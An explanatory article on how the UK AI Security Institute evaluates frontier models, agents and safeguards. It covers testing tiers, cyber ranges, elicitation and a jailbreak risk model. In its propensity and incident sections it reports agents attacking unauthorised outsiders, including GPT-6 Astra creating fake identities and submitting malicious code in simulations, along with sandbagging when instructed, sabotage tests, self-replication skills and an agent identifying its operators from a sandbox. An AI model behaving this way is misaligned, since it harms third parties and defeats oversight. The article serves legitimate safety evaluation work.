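# How the UK AI Security Institute tests models, agents and safeguards before deployment

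## What the institute tests, and the access it depends on

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the UK government. It tests the most advanced AI models, often before their developers release them, and advises ministers on what those models can do. Rishi Sunak's government launched it as the AI Safety Institute at an international summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and it took its present name on 14 February 2025. It was originally part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In July 2026 Andy Burnham's government divided up that department's functions and assigned AISI to the Cabinet Office, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026).

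The AI Security Institute (AISI) had about two dozen researchers in early 2024. Before the move to the Cabinet Office, it reported on its website more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year in funding and priority access to public computing worth over £1.5 billion. It is not a regulator and cannot license a model, stop a release or make a company hand a model over.

Interpreting the institute's results requires knowing which version of a system the testers used. A developer trains a large language model, trains it further to refuse harmful requests, and then usually adds filters on its inputs and outputs and monitors users' accounts. These protections against misuse are called safeguards. The public uses the deployed system, which is the model together with its safeguards, tools and access rules. Testers may instead get a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the training to refuse. If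 a tester asked about growing a dangerous pathogen, the helpful-only version might answer fully and the deployed system might refuse, and a report of either result would be accurate.

### Four techniques, four areas

In February 2024 the AI Safety Institute (2024) published its approach to evaluations, its term for structured tests of AI systems. It listed four techniques, which differ mainly in how much human effort they take and how closely they resemble real use.

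Of the institute's testing methods, automated question sets take the fewest resources. Staff write questions on a sensitive subject, put them to many models and compare the answers. In one early exercise they gave a series of models 101 microbiology questions, and accuracy rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. AISI describes such sets as "broad but shallow", and the results help staff decide what to examine more closely through red-teaming. Guided by those results, specialists spend time with a model, probing what it can do and trying to break its safeguards.

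Human uplift studies measure what a person can do with the model that they could not do with existing tools such as a search engine. In early work with the security firm Trail of Bits, AISI broke a cyber-attack into separate tasks and had experts judge how well language models did each one. The experts concluded that models might help a novice with a limited number of tasks, but this rested on their judgement, because nobody had measured how novices fared without a model. When AISI did compare models with web search, the two often gave users about the same level of information. Models sometimes went further by coaching and troubleshooting, but they were also frequently wrong, which AISI noted could leave a novice worse off.

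The remaining technique tests agents, which are models that use tools such as a web browser to carry out a task over many steps. At the Bletchley summit, AISI showed work by the evaluation group METR in which an agent was given a single instruction, to steal the login details of a student who had volunteered. The agent made a plan, researched the student accurately and drafted a convincing email, but it did not finish setting up the fake university website or an email account to send the message from. AISI presented this as a demonstration for policymakers, and one attempt cannot show how often an agent would succeed.

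AISI applied these techniques to four areas:

- Misuse covers whether models lower the barriers for people who want to do harm. AISI concentrated on chemical and biological weapons and on cyber-attacks, where the damage could be largest.
- Societal impacts covers effects on users and on society. In one test, a model told that a teenager liked French and history recommended a career as a diplomat 93% of the time if the parents were affluent and 13% of the time if they were less so.
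- Autonomous systems covers agents that might copy themselves online, deceive people or build AI more capable than themselves.
- Safeguards covers how well the protections stand up to someone trying to get round them, which in this early work took as little as basic prompting.

The list has since changed. By late 2024 the societal impacts team was also looking at criminal misuse, and AISI's website now gives separate headings to alignment (whether systems reliably behave as intended) and control (how to oversee them if they do not). The older division still explains much of what AISI asks companies for, because testing a model's biological knowledge works best without safeguards, while testing the safeguards requires them to be in place.

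AISI could not test every model, so it chose by estimated risk. It included both openly released models and those behind a company's access controls. To estimate risk, it used the computing power spent on training as a rough guide to capability and considered how widely available the model would be. It acknowledged that both measures were proxies and said it wanted better estimates. Training compute is an especially crude proxy because a small model with specialised skills can be more capable than its compute suggests.

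AISI keeps the details of its methods confidential, in its words "to prevent the risk of manipulation if revealed". A developer who knew the questions could tune a model to do badly on them and leave the dangerous ability intact. The drawback is that outsiders cannot rerun the sensitive tests, and AISI publishes only part of its results. It has partly offset this by releasing its general tools, including Inspect, the software in which it writes its evaluations.

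### One exercise, from preparation to report

In October 2024, the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* described how a test exercise runs. Staff called the scheme a pilot and an ideal they were still working towards, so it is best read as a design.

Staff do most of the thinking before anyone has access to the model. They first map pathways to harm, such as how writing code, a skill they can measure, might contribute to an attack on critical infrastructure. They then use that map to design the test. If the worry is an inexperienced attacker, for example, the prompts should read like a novice's, and AISI suggests taking them from recordings of novices at work.

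The team then preregisters the exercise, which means writing down the study's design before seeing the data so that nobody can adjust the question to suit the answer. AISI's preregistration covers the background, the tasks, the scoring, the comparisons and the kinds of headline claim that the results could support. Reviewers approve the experiments and a draft of the report before the team starts to connect the model. They do this early in large part because a release may be days or weeks away, and nobody will then have time to argue about methods.

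Staff cannot know which prompts, tools and settings will bring out a new model's best performance until they have the model, so the preregistration sets rules for finding them and leaves the final choices for later. This gives testers some room to influence the score. AISI mainly guards against this by tuning those choices on one set of tasks and testing the model on another.

AISI also prepares baselines in advance. It periodically runs its automated and agent tests on publicly available models so that it can compare a new model's scores with theirs. For some tests, the baseline is the performance of human experts or novices, depending on whom the risk model is about. Their internet access, time spent and incentives can all affect the human score, and therefore how capable the model appears in comparison.

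Once the company grants access, AISI keeps the work confidential by restricting each exercise to a named group of staff and giving both the company and the exercise code names. It also wants guarantees that the company will not log the tests, because logs would reveal the questions. It asks to talk regularly with the company's testers to learn what they have found and how they got the model to perform at its best.

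Testing then proceeds in tiers, and a worrying result in one triggers the next.

- Tier 1 is automated. The tests take a few days, and the whole process, including checks and reporting, takes one to two weeks. AISI rates its accuracy as low.
- Tier 2 adds manual work: tailored attempts to draw out the model's abilities, new attack strategies and some expert red-teaming. The tests take one to two weeks.
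- Tier 3 brings in full red-teaming and sometimes human uplift studies. It can take several weeks.

A model that raises concern at each stage would therefore need a month or more of testing. The process is weakest at Tier 1, because if Tier 1 misses a dangerous ability, nothing triggers the deeper tests that would have found it. AISI's list of unsolved questions includes how far the lower tiers can substitute for the higher ones.

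After testing, AISI reports to the company, ideally before release. The company decides what to do next. AISI accepts no responsibility for release decisions and does not declare any system safe.

### What each version of a model can reveal

*Early lessons* also lists four kinds of access that AISI needs from developers, each to answer a different question. They are the helpful-only version of the model, the version the company will release, the ability to switch safeguards on and off, and fine-tuning access, which lets testers train the model further themselves.

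| What AISI asks for | What a test can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only version | What the model can do when it does not refuse, and so roughly what is at stake if the safeguards fail | Whether any real user could get at those abilities |
| Release version, safeguards on | What users meet, and how hard an attacker has to work | Whether a failed task reflects inability or refusal |
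| Release version, some safeguards off | Which layer of protection stops a given request | How the layers hold up together |
| Fine-tuning access | Whether extra training adds dangerous skill or removes the habit of refusing | What people without such access can do |

AISI wants access to more than one version of a model because a score from one version alone can be misleading. Suppose a helpful-only version answers 80 of 100 hard questions about pathogens and the release version answers 10. A tester who saw only the lower score might think the model ignorant, while one who saw only the higher score might think the product dangerous. With both scores, a tester knows that the safeguards are blocking many answers and that the next step is to find out how easy they are to bypass. If an attack on the release version recovers 75 of the answers, the safeguards are weak. If the helpful-only version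 had also scored 10, weak safeguards would have mattered much less, at least for that subject.

The helpful-only score is still an imperfect guide to what an attacker would get. Attackers have to work on the release version, and an attack that gets past its refusals may also make its answers worse. Fine-tuning can have the opposite effect, and a company that sells it to customers has made it part of the deployed system. The helpful-only version of an openly released model is close to what the public has, because anyone who can download the model can try to train its refusals away.

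The model AISI tests may also differ from the one released. Because there is little time before a release, AISI has considered doing most of its testing on an earlier "proxy" model that resembles the final one, but nobody has settled how similar the two must be. A company may also keep training a model after testing ends, in which case even careful results describe a version that was never released.

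### The joint tests of 2024, and the models since

The UK and US institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models together and to share access to them. Later that year they jointly tested two unreleased models. The AI Security Institute published the results for Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 19 November and for OpenAI's o1 on 18 December. Both models are now only of historical interest, but the arrangement is still worth remembering because two competing companies each gave two governments early access when no British law required them to.

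AISI has continued to test leading models. In November 2025 it published work on how reliably three Claude models, including a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5, behaved as intended. In spring 2026 it reported on the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. That July it assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3 with CAISI, the US institute's successor. In September it published tests of GPT-6 Astra in simulated attacks on software supply chains, and in October it published an investigation of Claude Mythos 5 after an incident in its own cyber testing. A published result does not prove that AISI had early access to a model, and its summaries describe only the Opus 4.5 snapshot as pre-release.

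### Access by consent

The voluntary arrangement came under strain in September 2026, when the White House, which was not a party to it, asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. Politico first reported the request, which *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) traced to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior US official said the aim was to ensure American systems were secure before partners received the models, and described this as existing policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

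Anthropic had by then withheld its Mythos 5.1 model, which it said was available only to a set of US organisations while it worked with the US government to widen access. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* that this was the second time in a month the company had declined to submit a model.

The request was formally for a delay, but delaying pre-deployment testing can amount to refusing it. AISI's schedule calls for one to two weeks for the lightest tier of testing and several more for the deepest, and a company that releases a model soon after the American review leaves AISI without that time. AISI can still test the model after release, but that is too late for the company to fix a weakness before the public uses the model.

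The dispute was short. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its position and that developers could again give Britain early access, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The White House and the two companies did not immediately comment. The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models after work with developers and the US government, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). His statement is consistent with the Telegraph's report, but "evaluating" can also mean testing after release.

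The episode sharpened an argument about whether testing should have a legal basis. In November a House of Commons committee listed ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety, including the lack of statutory powers for model access. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access to models, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI and a company disagree about safety. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) agreed that an institute with no power to compel access depends on the companies' goodwill, but concluded that AISI should also prove its worth in ways that do not rely on its relationships with the leading labs.

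Ministers have not settled on one position. Narayan promised in October to "legislate wherever necessary", but the measures he announced concerned cyber defence and incident reporting. On 30 November Burnham proposed, as one of four principles for international agreement, that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risk. He described these experts to MPs as "potentially embedded within the AI labs", according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). He also offered companies AISI's help with independent evaluation, which they appear free to decline (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). A week later the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a British law requiring independent tests. He argued that if the country acted alone, it could lose access to technology developed overseas (Business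 Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026).

Reynolds and the committee both start from the fact that American and Chinese firms, outside Britain's jurisdiction, build most of the leading models. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, so the dispute is about whether companies would comply or stay out of the British market. September's events help the committee's case by showing that voluntary cooperation can fail for reasons unrelated to AISI or the companies. They don't settle the dispute, though, because a British statute would not have withdrawn the White House's request. It would have left Anthropic and OpenAI with two governments asking for opposite things.

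Even an effective law would guarantee only that testing happens. It would not require a company to act on a bad result, and the committee counts the lack of power to restrict or halt a deployment as a separate gap.

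## How capability and agent tests are built and run

Inspect, AISI's testing software, gives a model a task and scores the result. The UK government made it freely available on 10 May 2024. According to the government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* (2024), the intended users included start-ups, academics, AI developers and other governments.

### An agent test in Inspect

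Suppose a tester wants to know whether an agent can answer questions about a small library's records. The tester first writes a dataset, which is a list of samples. Each sample has an instruction ("find the book that is most overdue and submit its title"), the files the agent needs, and the correct answer, which the agent cannot see. One sample might include three months of loan records in two formats, with *Middlemarch* as the answer.

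The solver runs the model. It sends the model the instruction and a list of tools, here a command line and Python. The model replies with a command, and Inspect runs it and returns the output. This repeats until the model submits a title or reaches a limit on time or tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Testers use the term "scaffold" for the software around the model, including its tools, instructions and error handling.

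The commands run in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that contains a copy of the library's files and little else, so the original records are safe if the agent deletes the copy. The scorer then compares the submitted title with the correct one and gives a 1 if they match or a 0 if they don't. The log keeps every message, command and error.

Because the parts are separate, a tester can change one and keep the rest. They can compare models by running each through the same solver, or see how much of a model's score came from the scaffold by running that model through a better solver.

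AISI released a sandboxing toolkit for agent tests in August 2025. Large studies need many sandboxes at once. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave each attempt at a set of command-line tasks its own sandbox on a computing cluster and cut off any command that ran for more than three minutes. Sandboxes can still leak information. In April 2026 AISI reported that an agent in a sandbox on its research platform had identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its human operators was, despite countermeasures.

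The log matters because a score of 0 has many possible causes. The library agent might misread a date or refuse to open records that contain borrowers' names, or its Python tool might crash. For AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, staff reviewed 6,390 transcripts of test runs and found problems including refusals and faulty tools, either of which can make a model look less able than it is.

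A single transcript can run to dozens of pages, so nobody can read thousands of them closely. Inspect Scout analyses transcripts in bulk, and AISI published a step-by-step guide to it in early 2026. Transect, which followed in October, helps a person trace one agent's work, decide what to look at closely and check an interpretation against the transcript.

### Three ways to score an agent

The simplest agent tests in AISI's cyber work are capture-the-flag tasks, in which the agent has to find a short piece of hidden text. It either finds the text or doesn't, so nobody has to judge the quality of the answer. Testers run each task several times. For the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, AISI usually ran each task ten times, so a model that succeeded three times scored 0.3 on that task. AISI averaged these scores and calculated the uncertainty from how much they varied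 between tasks.

AISI sorts the tasks by how much cybersecurity experience a person would need to complete them. Apprentice tasks require one to three years, practitioner tasks three to ten, and expert tasks at least ten. In late 2023 the best models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice tasks. By the time of the report they completed half, and in 2025 AISI tested the first model to complete any expert task. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of expert tasks, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

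A capture-the-flag task tests one skill at a time, whereas a real attack needs many in sequence. A cyber range is a simulated network in which the agent must carry out the whole sequence, and testers count how many steps it completes. This gives partial credit, which is useful when no model can finish, but an average can hide large differences between attempts. On one range, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps over ten attempts. It completed all 32 in three of those attempts, so the other seven must have averaged about 18.

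The remaining measure is task length, or "time horizon": how long a task would take a human expert if the model can complete it with a given reliability. AISI adapted the method from METR. It estimates the human time for each task, records how often the model succeeds, and fits a curve in which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. In its usual form the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b·ln t)),

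where t is the human time and a and b come from the model's results. Setting the probability to 0.8 gives t = e^((a − ln 4)/b), the 80% horizon. Setting it to 0.5 gives e^(a/b), which is longer. If b is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of an hour has an 80% horizon of only 15 minutes, so two published horizons are comparable only if they use the same threshold.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes at the 80% threshold, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. The human times behind such figures are rough because AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest.

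Even so, the horizon has grown quickly. In November 2025 AISI estimated that it was doubling every eight months, or nearly tripling each year. By February 2026 AISI had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, which is nearly sixfold growth a year. Leaving out any one model gave estimates between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat both trends by a wide margin. AISI could not tell whether they marked a new trend or a one-off jump, because its tasks had become too easy. Only six took a person eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

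### Biology, software and self-replication

The Trends Report also covers software tasks. In late 2023 the best models completed fewer than 5% of those that would take a person at least an hour, and by mid-2025 they completed over 40%. In biology and chemistry, AISI compared models with experts who had PhDs or equivalent experience, using more than 280 open-ended questions in each subject. The report puts the best models up to 60% above the experts in biology in relative terms, which means they scored about 61% compared with the experts' 38%.

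AISI has tried to measure the steps between answering questions and doing laboratory work. It found that people without a scientific background who used a leading model as well as the internet had 4.7 times the odds (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9) of writing a workable protocol for a procedure with viruses, compared with those who used only the internet. Odds are different from success rates. If 20% of the internet-only group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean a success rate of about 54% in the other group. Agents did less well at designing plasmids, which are small rings of DNA. They could find the pieces in online databases but struggled to complete a whole design.

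RepliBench, which AISI introduced in April 2025, tests the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet without help. Its 20 evaluations cover four areas: obtaining a model's weights (the numbers that make it up), obtaining computing power, copying the model onto that computing power, and keeping it running there. The tasks include simplified versions of passing a financial service's identity checks and buying time from a cloud provider. On 11 of the evaluations, AISI found that the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time and that two models exceeded 60% by summer 2025.

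A model would have to get through every stage in a row, undetected, to replicate itself, so the 60% figure is not its chance of doing so. A model with a 60% chance at each of four independent stages would get through all four about 13% of the time, and the models AISI tested were weaker at the later stages.

### Results on the cyber ranges

In March 2026 AISI published a study of seven models on two ranges it had built. "The Last Ones" simulates an attack on a company network in 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" concerns operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. None of the models finished either range.

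Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones the following month. AISI gave it ten attempts with up to 100 million tokens each. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, had the same allowance and averaged 16 steps. Mythos Preview failed to finish Cooling Tower, but it got stuck on that range's ordinary office systems, so the test barely measured its skill with industrial equipment.

Anthropic then gave AISI a version of the same model from later in its development. This version finished The Last Ones twice as often and was the first model to finish Cooling Tower.

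| Range | Model | Attempts that finished |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

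Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 7% and 65%, so the table can't show that the newer checkpoint was twice as good, or that GPT-5.5 was worse.

The results on Zero Energy are much clearer. It is the hardest of a series of ranges that AISI built after April in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre. The older ranges contained weaknesses planted for the agent to find. For Zero Energy, AISI set up a company network with stronger security and planted no route in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two newest OpenAI models still found a route in every completed run. GPT-6 Astra has only 11 runs in the table because an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped its twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All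 12 Tests* (2026).

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also noted that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI ran all the tests with the models' cyber safeguards switched off, so the results do not describe the released versions.

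Openly released models, whose safeguards users can remove, have been catching up with closed ones. In July 2026 AISI estimated that the leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were four to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

### Why a score depends on elicitation

All these scores depend on elicitation, the work testers do to get a model to perform as well as it can. In July 2025 AISI published a structured protocol for elicitation experiments, to make risk assessments better calibrated. In one example from the Trends Report, staff spent two weeks improving a model's scaffold, changing its instructions, its command-line tool and the way it handled long tasks. The model's success rate on cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The improved scaffold needed about 87% fewer tokens than the original to reach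 a 25% success rate.

Letting the agent work for longer is a simpler way to raise a score. Until late 2025 this made little difference, because agents tended to lose track of what they were doing or fail to recover from mistakes. In March 2026 AISI and the security company Irregular reported that newer models could make good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, according to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*.

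Suppose an agent tries four library tasks five times each, and the tester notes how many tokens it had used when it succeeded.

| Task | Time for a person | Tokens at each success (millions) | Successes within 2.5 million | Successes within 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the most overdue book | 10 minutes | 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.5, 0.9 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Merge two catalogues | 1 hour | 1.2, 1.8, 3, 4, 9 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
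| Repair a damaged loans database | 4 hours | 12, 18, 30 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Build and test a new loans system | 12 hours | 41 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

When the same agent's limit is raised from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million, it succeeds in 14 of 20 attempts (70%) instead of 7 (35%). The longest task it completes at least 80% of the time goes from ten minutes to an hour. A reader who saw only the lower score would not know that the agent could repair the database.

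The smaller budget reduces performance most on the longest tasks, and AISI has found the same pattern in its real tests. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from the summer of 2026, reports that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute and millions on one that takes an hour. No model finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifted one recent model's 80% horizon from about 40 minutes to 4 hours, and that of the best models from roughly 2 hours to 14. In May the longest task in the suite took a person 12 hours, so the 14-hour figure is an extrapolation unless AISI has since added longer tasks.

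Token budgets also affect how fast progress appears. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. AISI nonetheless kept the lower limit for its published doubling times. With no limit, models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a horizon.

Larger token budgets raise scores much more on some tasks than on others. McFadyen and colleagues tested up to 12 models on seven sets of tasks, with budgets well above the usual ones. Scores rose by about 12 percentage points on both a set of hard mathematics problems and a broad exam of expert knowledge, but by only 0.3 points on a medical test. The gains were also small on two software tests, where the usual budgets were already large. According to AISI, extra work helps most when an agent can check its own results,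 for example by running its code.

Some of the improvement came from feedback that a real user might not have. In one version of the experiment, the model received feedback on whether each answer was right and could try again. On the expert exam, repeated attempts added 25 points with this feedback and 9 without it. This feedback is more realistic for capture-the-flag tasks, because an attacker can usually tell whether an attack has worked.

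The right token budget is lower for a test meant to represent a casual misuser than for one meant to represent a well-funded group. Even at 50 million tokens, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Testing gets expensive because many tasks are repeated many times, so AISI has released optstop, a tool that stops testing where the estimate is already precise and continues where it is not. McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing scores across a range of budgets so that readers can choose the budget that matches their concern.

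### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Besides capability, AISI tests what models tend to do (their propensity), because a model may be able to do something harmful but never do it unless someone asks. When testers measure capability, they tell the agent exactly what to achieve and help it as much as they can. But for propensity they have to leave the choice open, because a model that attacks a network when told to has shown only that it follows instructions.

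The Trends Report found that models could sandbag, or deliberately do badly on a test, when told to. AISI then ran an automated monitor over more than 2,700 transcripts from its past tests and found no model reasoning about underperforming without being told to. This supports the capability scores, but the monitor could have missed a model that didn't write such reasoning down.

In April 2026 AISI published an update on how it tests whether models would sabotage AI safety research. Developers increasingly use models to do that research, and a model good enough to help with a safety experiment could also spoil one in ways that are hard to notice. The tests examine a model's propensity to do this, which capability scores would not reveal.

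AISI tested GPT-6 Astra for a different kind of misconduct before the model's release and published the results in September 2026. It measured how often the model would carry out supply-chain attacks, which reach a target by tampering with software the target relies on, when its only instruction was to complete a cyber test. The tests followed several incidents, including one of AISI's own in July, in which agents taking a cyber test had attacked real outsiders, sometimes through supply-chain attacks.

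AISI used Petri to test whether an agent would attack targets it had no permission to attack. In Petri, language models simulate the whole setting, so none of the agent's actions reach the outside world. An automated process wrote a wide range of scenarios, each naming a target that the agent was allowed to attack. AISI counted how often the agent attacked anyone else, such as the volunteers who maintain open-source software. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that the institute switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity so that it could see what the model would attempt without them.

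GPT-6 Astra carried out supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI's simulations (Constantin, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, 2026). It created fake identities and submitted malicious code to simulated open-source projects. The rate for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, was 6.3% (ctsd, *GPT-6 Astra*, 2026).

The comparison between the models is more informative than either rate. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) reports that the instructions for generating scenarios included guidance on which situations were likely to bring out the behaviour. The 29.2% rate therefore does not estimate how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use, and a different set of scenarios would have produced a different number. The choice of scenarios less easily explains the gap between the two models, which suggests that the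 newer one was more inclined to overstep.

AISI continued this work in November with 100 simulated scenarios, as part of its investigation of Claude Mythos 5's conduct in the July incident. According to *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), the researchers could also read the full written reasoning of every model they analysed. This helps them determine whether a model that attacked an outsider had misunderstood the limits of the test or had understood them and gone ahead, which they cannot tell from an attack rate. The cyber classifiers were off here too, so the released systems might have blocked some of the attempts.

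## How safeguards are tested

In a safeguard test, the protections stay on, and testers measure how much skill, time and money it takes to get past them. They still need the unprotected model for comparison, because an attack matters only if it extracts useful answers.

The institute tests three layers of safeguards: trained refusals, filters on inputs and outputs, and account monitoring, which can lead to a ban. A refusal does little more than make an attacker try again, but each attempt that a filter flags moves the account closer to a ban.

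An attack that gets past these layers is called a jailbreak. A jailbreak that works for only one question does limited damage, because someone trying to build a weapon needs answers to many questions and would have to find a new jailbreak for each. A universal jailbreak works across a range of harmful requests. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) defines it strictly as a procedure, simple enough to automate, that makes the protected model answer any question as an unrestricted model would. Whoever finds one can reuse it or post it online for people who couldn't have found it themselves.

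### Five steps for developers

AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025, recommends a procedure for developers to follow when they test their own protections.

1. The developer states what the safeguards must achieve. A usage policy that forbids malicious cyber-attacks becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent users from carrying them out with the model. The requirement should also say which attackers the developer has in mind, since a bored teenager and a criminal gang call for different defences.
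2. The developer lists the safeguards it plans to use. System safeguards, such as refusals and filters, stop people who have access from getting harmful help. Access safeguards, such as identity checks, keep dangerous people out. Maintenance safeguards, such as a process for fixing new jailbreaks, keep the rest effective.
3. The developer gathers evidence that the safeguards work, for example from red-teaming, automated attacks and fixed sets of harmful requests. AISI wants outsiders either to collect some of this evidence or to assess it.
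4. The developer plans regular retests, because people keep inventing new jailbreaks.
5. The developer decides whether the evidence and the plan together meet the requirement. AISI recommends showing the reasoning to relevant outsiders and publishing a version of it, with redactions if necessary.

The procedure has no pass mark, so a developer could follow every step, learn that experts need seven hours to break its system, and still not know whether that is enough.

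### From bypass time to an estimate of risk

In May 2025, AISI and collaborators from Redwood Research, MATS and MIT responded to that problem with an example safety case, which AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* introduced. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each claim, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. In the example, an imaginary developer has an assistant that, without safeguards, could help a novice (someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000) cause large-scale harm. The developer has to show that safeguards keep the expected harm below a chosen threshold.

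The developer starts with red-teaming. Specialists write a set of requests that represents the route to harm, and red-teamers earn money by getting them answered. Graders score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the unprotected model gives). This produces a curve for each red-teamer of requests fulfilled against time spent. Bans would interrupt the work, so the developer leaves the accounts open and adds to a red-teamer's recorded time whenever the system would have banned them. A separate team tests how hard it is to get a new account, which determines how much time to add.

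These curves feed into what Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model. It calculates the expected harm per year as

R = a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage done by each success, f(t) describes how long people are willing to keep trying, and p(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends time t. The developer calculates R for a world without the assistant and again for a world with the protected assistant. The difference is the harm the assistant adds.

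The calculation treats safeguards as a delay. Suppose a novice makes Q requests a month and needs E(r) extra months to get r requests past the safeguards. Work that would take r/Q months with an unprotected model then takes r/Q + E(r) months.

In an example with made-up numbers, ten people a year make an attempt, each success does £1 billion of damage, and the threshold is £50 million a year. A novice would send an unprotected model 20 requests a month. Red-teaming suggests that getting each request past the safeguards takes two working days, or 40 days for all 20. With 20 working days in a month, the safeguards add two months, so one month's progress takes three months.

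| Time each person will spend | People per year | Chance of success without AI | With the unprotected model | With the protected model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 6 | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 3 months | 3 | 1% | 5% | 1% |
| 9 months | 1 | 4% | 20% | 5% |
| Expected successes per year | | 0.07 | 0.41 | 0.08 |

The unprotected model adds 0.34 expected successes a year, or £340 million of damage. The protected model adds 0.01, or £10 million, which is below the threshold.

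A universal jailbreak changes the result because an attacker needs to find it only once. If finding it takes a novice two months, someone prepared to spend nine months still gets seven months of unrestricted help. If someone posts it online, the delay almost disappears and the added damage returns to about £340 million.

The imaginary developer therefore keeps testing after release, and commits to strengthening the safeguards or restricting access within a month of seeing the risk rise towards the threshold. In a simulation by Clymer and colleagues, the risk took three months to cross the threshold after a universal jailbreak appeared, because novices needed time to make use of it. The three-month figure depends on the example's settings, and the one-month deadline is a placeholder. A month would be far too slow for a harm that someone could cause within days, and the paper doesn't solve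 that case.

The method also works less well when there are many routes to harm, because no manageable set of requests can represent them all. Even for a single route, several inputs come from expert judgement, including how many people will try to use it and how patient they are. Clymer and colleagues call the method "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and accept that some of its assumptions are false. Developers can choose pessimistic values, but overly pessimistic ones produce false alarms. The model is probably most useful for showing which assumptions a release decision depends on.

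### What the tests have found

In the early tests the AI Safety Institute reported in February 2024, basic prompting was enough to bypass the safeguards, so bypassing them took hardly any time.

The Trends Report of December 2025 shows that the best protections had become much stronger. AISI compared two leading systems, which it did not name, released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. An expert red-teamer tested each for a universal jailbreak that would extract answers to requests about biological misuse. Finding one took 10 minutes on one system, because a publicly known weakness was still exploitable, but more than seven hours on the other, where it required a new attack. AISI puts the difference at roughly 40 times the effort.

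This comparison covers only two systems, in one of the most heavily defended subjects, so it shows what a determined developer can achieve but is weak evidence about the industry's average. The times are also how long experts took. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer to develop a similar attack, though a novice could use one that someone else has published.

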